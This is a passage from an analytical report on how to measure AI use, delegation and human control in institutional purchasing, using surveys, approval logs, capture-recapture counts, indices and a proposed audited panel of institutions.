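Courts can obtain much more detail, but only about one dispute at a time. A supplier that challenges a contract award might get a court to order the release of the AI's ranking and the buyer's approval record, and a judge can question the buyer under oath about those 40 seconds. Such cases are not representative, since suppliers sue only when they suspect something. The records are also available only if the institution kept the log, and many institutions have no reason to store rejected options for years.

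Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in Germany and several other European countries, could learn what managers don't hear, such as whether staff feel free to reject a recommendation. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A council could accept approval logs on the condition that managers never use them to discipline individuals.

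That condition would address a serious drawback. A log that measures how long each buyer looks at an order also measures how fast each buyer works. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers under algorithmic management, found that when recorded data were wrong, workers depended on their managers to fix the problem. Buyers with a low catch rate would likewise depend on their managers if the planted errors were unfair or their workload was impossible.

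Surveillance would also spoil the data. Buyers could leave records open while they did something else if managers rewarded longer reviews, or meet a 2% target for overrides by changing orders of 1,000 boxes to 1,010. The institution can reduce both problems by reporting results for teams and deleting individual times after a few weeks. But a team average can hide one person who approves everything. If four people in a team of five each catch 30% of errors and the fifth catches none, the average is 24%, which makes the whole team look slightly careless.

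Confidentiality is easier to protect, because researchers need totals, not the prices and suppliers in individual orders. But some totals are sensitive too. If a hospital group revealed that nobody reviews orders below £5,000, or that its staff miss most altered bank details, fraudsters would know what to try. The group could give the precise figures to a regulator and publish broad ranges a year later, once it had fixed the worst weaknesses.

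## Combining the sources into an estimate

Very few institutions publish logs detailed enough to show who controls their purchases, so an estimate for a whole country has to draw on sources that count firms, systems, contracts or API calls. The share of firms that use AI in purchasing equals the share that use AI at all, multiplied by the share of AI-using firms that use it in purchasing. If the second share in this calculation comes from different firms, a different period or a set of API calls, the product is not a valid estimate of how many firms use AI in purchasing.

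### AI in purchasing at US firms

The U.S. calculation starts from the Census Bureau's finding that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The next factor is the share of those firms that used it in sourcing, the bureau's category for purchasing and supply chains.

Sales and marketing provides a test of the method, because both factors and the answer are public. Multiplying the 18% of firms that reported using AI by the 52% of AI users that used it for sales and marketing gives 9% of all firms. But Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports about 15% from the same survey. The likely reason is that the 18% covers two weeks, while the questions about functions cover six months. A firm that used AI only for a summer advertising campaign could truthfully answer no to the general question and yes to the one about marketing. Dividing 15%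 by 52% suggests that about 29% of firms had used AI in at least one function over six months.

Summaries of the survey rank sourcing among the least common uses without giving its percentage. Production also ranks near the bottom, so its percentage can serve as a guide. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that in North Carolina, where AI use closely tracks the national average, 2% of businesses used AI in production and 8% in customer service. That 2% is about 7% of the firms that used AI in any function. If sourcing has the same share, 1.3% of US firms used AI for it over two weeks (18% × 7%) and 2% over six months (29% × 7%). Sourcing ranks below customer service, so 8% is a reasonable upper limit. The two-week figure implies a limit of about 7%, which is a little too strict.

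AI is therefore used in some part of purchasing at perhaps 1% to 2% of US firms, counting each firm equally. An employment-weighted estimate would start from 32% and would also need an employment-weighted share for sourcing. That share is probably higher than the unweighted one, because firms that handle thousands of invoices have more to gain from automating them.

The calculation can estimate use but not delegation, which would require the share of these firms that let AI buy something without a person deciding each case. Anthropic's automation share for API traffic, about 75% in November 2025, can't replace that figure because it is a share of records, not of firms. Suppose 20 firms use AI in purchasing. One sends 750 automated requests a day, and the other 19 send 250 between them, all questions from buyers. The automation share is 75%, although only one firm automates anything. If every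 firm sent the same mix of requests, the share would still be 75%, but all 20 firms would automate something.

The Census question about replaced tasks provides a count of firms, but it doesn't separate purchasing from other work. Nationally, 10.1% of AI-using businesses reported that AI had replaced an employee's task, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71% replaced only a small number, so about 3% of AI-using firms, or fewer than 1% of all firms, replaced more. These figures can't be applied to purchasing, because a retailer that uses AI for both stock forecasts and advertisements may have replaced only a copywriter's tasks.

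IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a figure of 5% for AI agents in supply chain or inventory management, but this isn't directly comparable with the Census estimate because the surveys cover different populations. In the IDM survey, 36% of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and the results cover many countries, weighted by their contribution to global GDP. Combining the two figures would make agents more than twice as common in purchasing as AI of any kind, which is impossible because agents are a type of AI.

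Even official surveys can mislead when researchers combine them. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) applied this ratio to the 7% of US firms that used AI in production in early 2025, and predicted that 34% used it for any purpose. When the Census Bureau broadened its question that November, it found 17%, half the predicted share. The European survey lists eight technologies, which probably prompts more firms to answer yes. The prediction may still be closer to the truth than the Census figure.

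To estimate delegation, the Census Bureau could add one question, asking firms that use AI in sourcing whether, in the last six months, AI had chosen a supplier, set an order quantity or approved a payment without a person deciding that case. If the survey again received 117,000 responses and 2% of those firms used AI in sourcing, about 2,300 would answer. The margin of error would be around two percentage points in a simple random sample. The bureau should also ask what share of purchases, by value, AI handled this way, so that a firm that automates only its office supply orders doesn't count the same as one that automates all its purchasing.

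To measure control, researchers would have to ask in the survey how many of the AI's proposals staff had changed, and whether staff had a practical chance to change the rest. Few managers could answer accurately from memory, so researchers would also need records from some of the firms.

### Estimating systems that are on neither list

Researchers can also count AI systems instead of firms. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, recommends this because one firm may have both a purchased assistant and a forecasting model it built itself, and a single answer about the firm mixes the two. The paper defines an application as a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose within an organisation, and classifies applications by novelty, source, technology and objective. To describe control, the classification would also need to cover who can change the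 output.

Any list of systems is likely to be incomplete, but the overlap between two lists can indicate how many systems both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, is best known from ecology. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them. If half the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government register lists 200 AI systems, and a search of contracts finds 120, of which 60 are also in the register. The register contains half of the systems that researchers found through contracts. If it also contains half of all systems, there are 400 in total. For lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ systems with *m* in common, the estimated total is:

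*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 200 × 120 / 60 = 400

Together the lists contain 260 different systems (200 + 120 − 60), so an estimated 140 are on neither. Chance alone gives the estimated total of 400 a margin of error of about 60.

The method works only if researchers can tell when two entries describe the same system. In an example from Castellacci, KPMG used an AI assistant sold by the software company SAP on its own archive of past software migrations. A contract for such a system might name only SAP's product, while a register entry might describe it as a migration tool. If researchers missed 20 of the 60 matches in the invented example because of differences like this, the estimate would rise from 400 to 600.

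The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a system in the contracts is as likely as any other to be in the register. Embedded AI violates this assumption. Suppose the government also has 300 AI features that arrived in updates to its accounting and purchasing software. They are on neither list, because officials never noticed them and the contracts are older than the updates. The true total is now 700, but the lists and their overlap are unchanged, so the estimate is still 400, as it would be if there were 3,000 such features. Capture-recapture can estimate only how many systems both lists missed by chance, so it leaves out any type of system that neither list could include.

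To account for embedded AI that both lists miss, technicians could inspect all the software in a few randomly chosen departments. Another list compiled like the first two would miss these systems too. If the technicians found 50 AI systems, only 20 of which were on either list, the lists would cover about 40% of systems, not the 65% that capture-recapture implied. The estimate would then be 260 ÷ 0.4, or 650. This figure is rough because the sample contains only 50 systems.

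### Existing indices and trackers

Several projects have tried to describe AI's influence more broadly. One is *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard explicitly about gradual disempowerment, which aims to collect metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, alongside recent news. Its introduction lists labour, creativity, governance, companionship and decision-making, but not purchasing, logistics or scheduling, and it does not explain how to weight the areas against each other.

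*Tracking AI Control Progression*, an anonymous website, mentions logistics and scheduling. It places 12 AI systems on a six-stage scale from dependence to "de facto control", and gives a red flag to any system predicted to reach the next stage within 30 days. Four systems are red, four yellow and four green. The site doesn't explain how the ratings are made, so they are not useful evidence. The scale is also questionable because it places delegation between dependence and control, although control can exist without delegation.

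*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a more careful measure, though it has no data or weights yet. The index would describe the power that academia, civil society, the technology sector and government have over one another. For each pair of groups, it would cover the resources one has, how it uses them, which of the other's actions it can affect and by how much, and the costs to both sides. Experts would choose the indicators through the Delphi method, answering anonymously over several rounds and seeing a summary of the panel's views after each.

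The index would deliberately leave out the power of algorithms themselves, so it would not measure the share of a hospital group's purchasing that AI controls. It could still help measure dependence, because it includes how much one party would lose by refusing another. For a hospital group, that loss would include the expense of replacing its purchasing software if it rejected the vendor's new terms.

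Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues point out that well-known indices, such as the Human Development Index, have influenced policy by making a complicated subject easy to compare, but they warn that different dimensions of power may not be comparable. The same problem would affect an index of AI in the back office. Suppose one hospital group scores 80 out of 100 for use and 20 for control, and another scores 40 and 50. With equal weights, the first group's index is 50 and the second's is 45. If control counts twice as much as use, the scores become 40 and 47, which reverses the ranking. Separate figures for use, delegation, dependence and control would be more informative.

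### A panel of institutions

To produce those figures, researchers could follow a fixed panel of, say, 600 hospitals, local governments, retailers and hauliers. Twice a year, they would ask about ordering, choosing suppliers, approving invoices and scheduling staff. The Census survey could not easily do this because, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, it excludes public administration and replaces its whole sample every year.

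The panel needs only a few questions about each function, and auditors can check the answers against records. For ordering, they might be:

| Topic | Question | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | What share of last month's orders, by value, did AI place without a person deciding each case? | Approval settings and order logs |
| Override | How many of the AI's proposals did staff see, and how many did they change or reject? | Original proposals and final orders |
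| Fallback | When did staff last work without the AI, and what share of normal volume did they handle? | Results of switch-off exercises |
| Supplier | Which companies provide the software and the model behind it? | Contracts and vendors' subprocessor lists |

Researchers would have to test the wording first, since managers may disagree about what counts as a person deciding. The U.S. Census Bureau ran two rounds of such tests on its AI questions.

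Following the same institutions each year makes changes easier to detect. Suppose that 120 of the 600 delegate some ordering in one year and 150 in the next, a rise from 20% to 25%. If researchers drew a new sample each year, the margin of error for the rise would be 4.7 percentage points, barely smaller than the rise itself. If they followed the same institutions and found that 40 had started delegating and 10 had stopped, the margin would be 2.3 points. The 10 that stopped would also help show whether institutions can take work back. Some institutions would close, merge or leave the panel, so researchers would have to replace them with similar ones and report how many had left.

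Each year, auditors would check the answers of 60 randomly chosen institutions against their logs. Suppose that 120 of the panel's 600 institutions report delegating orders and 480 report that they don't. Auditors check 12 of the 120 and confirm that nine delegate. They also check 48 of the 480 and find that six delegate, perhaps because an update changed the approval settings. Applying these rates to the whole panel gives 90 + 60, or 150 institutions, so the best estimate is 25% instead of the reported 20%. With only 60 audits, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 34%, so the audits would reveal only large errors in the answers unless researchers paid for more audits. Auditors could also run planted-error tests at these institutions.

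### How forecasters could use the panel

*I started with a workplace question*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions, how much influence people retain and what thresholds apply. Forecasters should set such thresholds before the data arrive, because otherwise almost any result could seem to confirm what they already believed. They could estimate the probability of each of these outcomes by the end of 2029, for example:

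- More than a quarter of the institutions let AI place most of their orders, by value, without a person deciding each case.
- Reviewers at the typical institution catch fewer than half of the planted errors.
- Fewer than half of the institutions can handle 50% of their normal volume for a week without AI.

If institutions delegated a lot of work to AI but reviewers still caught most errors and staff could still do the work themselves, the institutions would not have lost much control. A fall in both reviewers' catch rate and staff's ability to work without AI would be better evidence for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, though only within the back office.

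The survey questions also have to stay the same. A forecaster who predicted in September 2025 that the Census Bureau's rate of AI use would pass 15% by the end of the year would have been right only because the bureau changed its question. If researchers have to improve the wording, they should ask half the panel the old question and half the new one for at least one round. They also need a rule for missing data. The Census survey missed three collection periods because of the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, according to the bureau. Because the estimates are uncertain, forecasters should decide in advance whether a threshold counts as crossed when the central estimate passes it or only when the whole plausible range does.

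The panel could also ask institutions about their plans. In August 2024, the share of US firms expecting to use AI within six months began to rise faster, while actual use stayed on its earlier trend. EIG found that actual use sped up at the beginning of 2025. This is only modest evidence that managers could foresee changes in delegation, because it is one turning point in a survey about use. They would probably be worse at foreseeing a loss of skill.

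Once the results are in, forecasters can use the Brier score to compare their accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Scores on dozens of such questions over several years might show whether people who expect disempowerment predict institutions' behaviour better than those who doubt it, though a few questions would not be enough to identify the best forecaster.

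### Objections to the panel

Most of the panel's cost would be for audits. If each audit took ten working days, 60 audits would take 600 days, or roughly a year's work for three auditors. If institutions spent two hours on each questionnaire, they would spend 2,400 hours a year. The Census AI supplement took businesses about 39,000 hours, at 20 minutes for each of 117,000 responses. The panel would be much smaller, so it could not give reliable figures for every industry or region. A cheaper pilot could start with 100 public hospitals, whose accounts auditors already examine.

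Institutions might also manipulate the figures once a regulator set targets. If hospitals had to keep delegated orders below 20% of purchases, a hospital group could tell a clerk to click "approve" on every order. Recorded delegation would fall to zero, but people would have no more control than before. Planted errors would expose this, but an institution could then train staff to recognise them. The best protection is probably to use the panel only for statistics, with no penalties or rewards for individual institutions. Regulators could still inspect institutions separately, but they could not use the panel's data to choose which ones.

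Companies may object that their answers would reveal trade secrets, such as which supplier they use or how far they have automated. The panel would need legal protection similar to that for U.S. Census Bureau surveys. By law, the Bureau may use businesses' responses only to produce statistics and may not publish them in a way that identifies a business. Researchers would also have to combine small categories, since a figure for the ports in one region might describe a single company. Even with the Bureau's legal protection, only about 10% of businesses answered the Census AI supplement, so the panel might have to pay institutions or make participation compulsory.

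The most serious objection is that the panel's data would help attackers choose targets. A criminal or a hostile state could use a file naming the hospitals that can't order supplies without one vendor's software. Publishing only national totals would reduce this risk, and researchers could report how concentrated the suppliers are without naming them. The confidential file could still leak, so researchers should store institutions' names separately from their answers and delete the link when an institution leaves the panel. Attackers can already learn a good deal from public contracts and vendors' customer lists, but without such a panel, a health ministry may not know how many of its hospitals would be unable to order supplies if one vendor's software failed.
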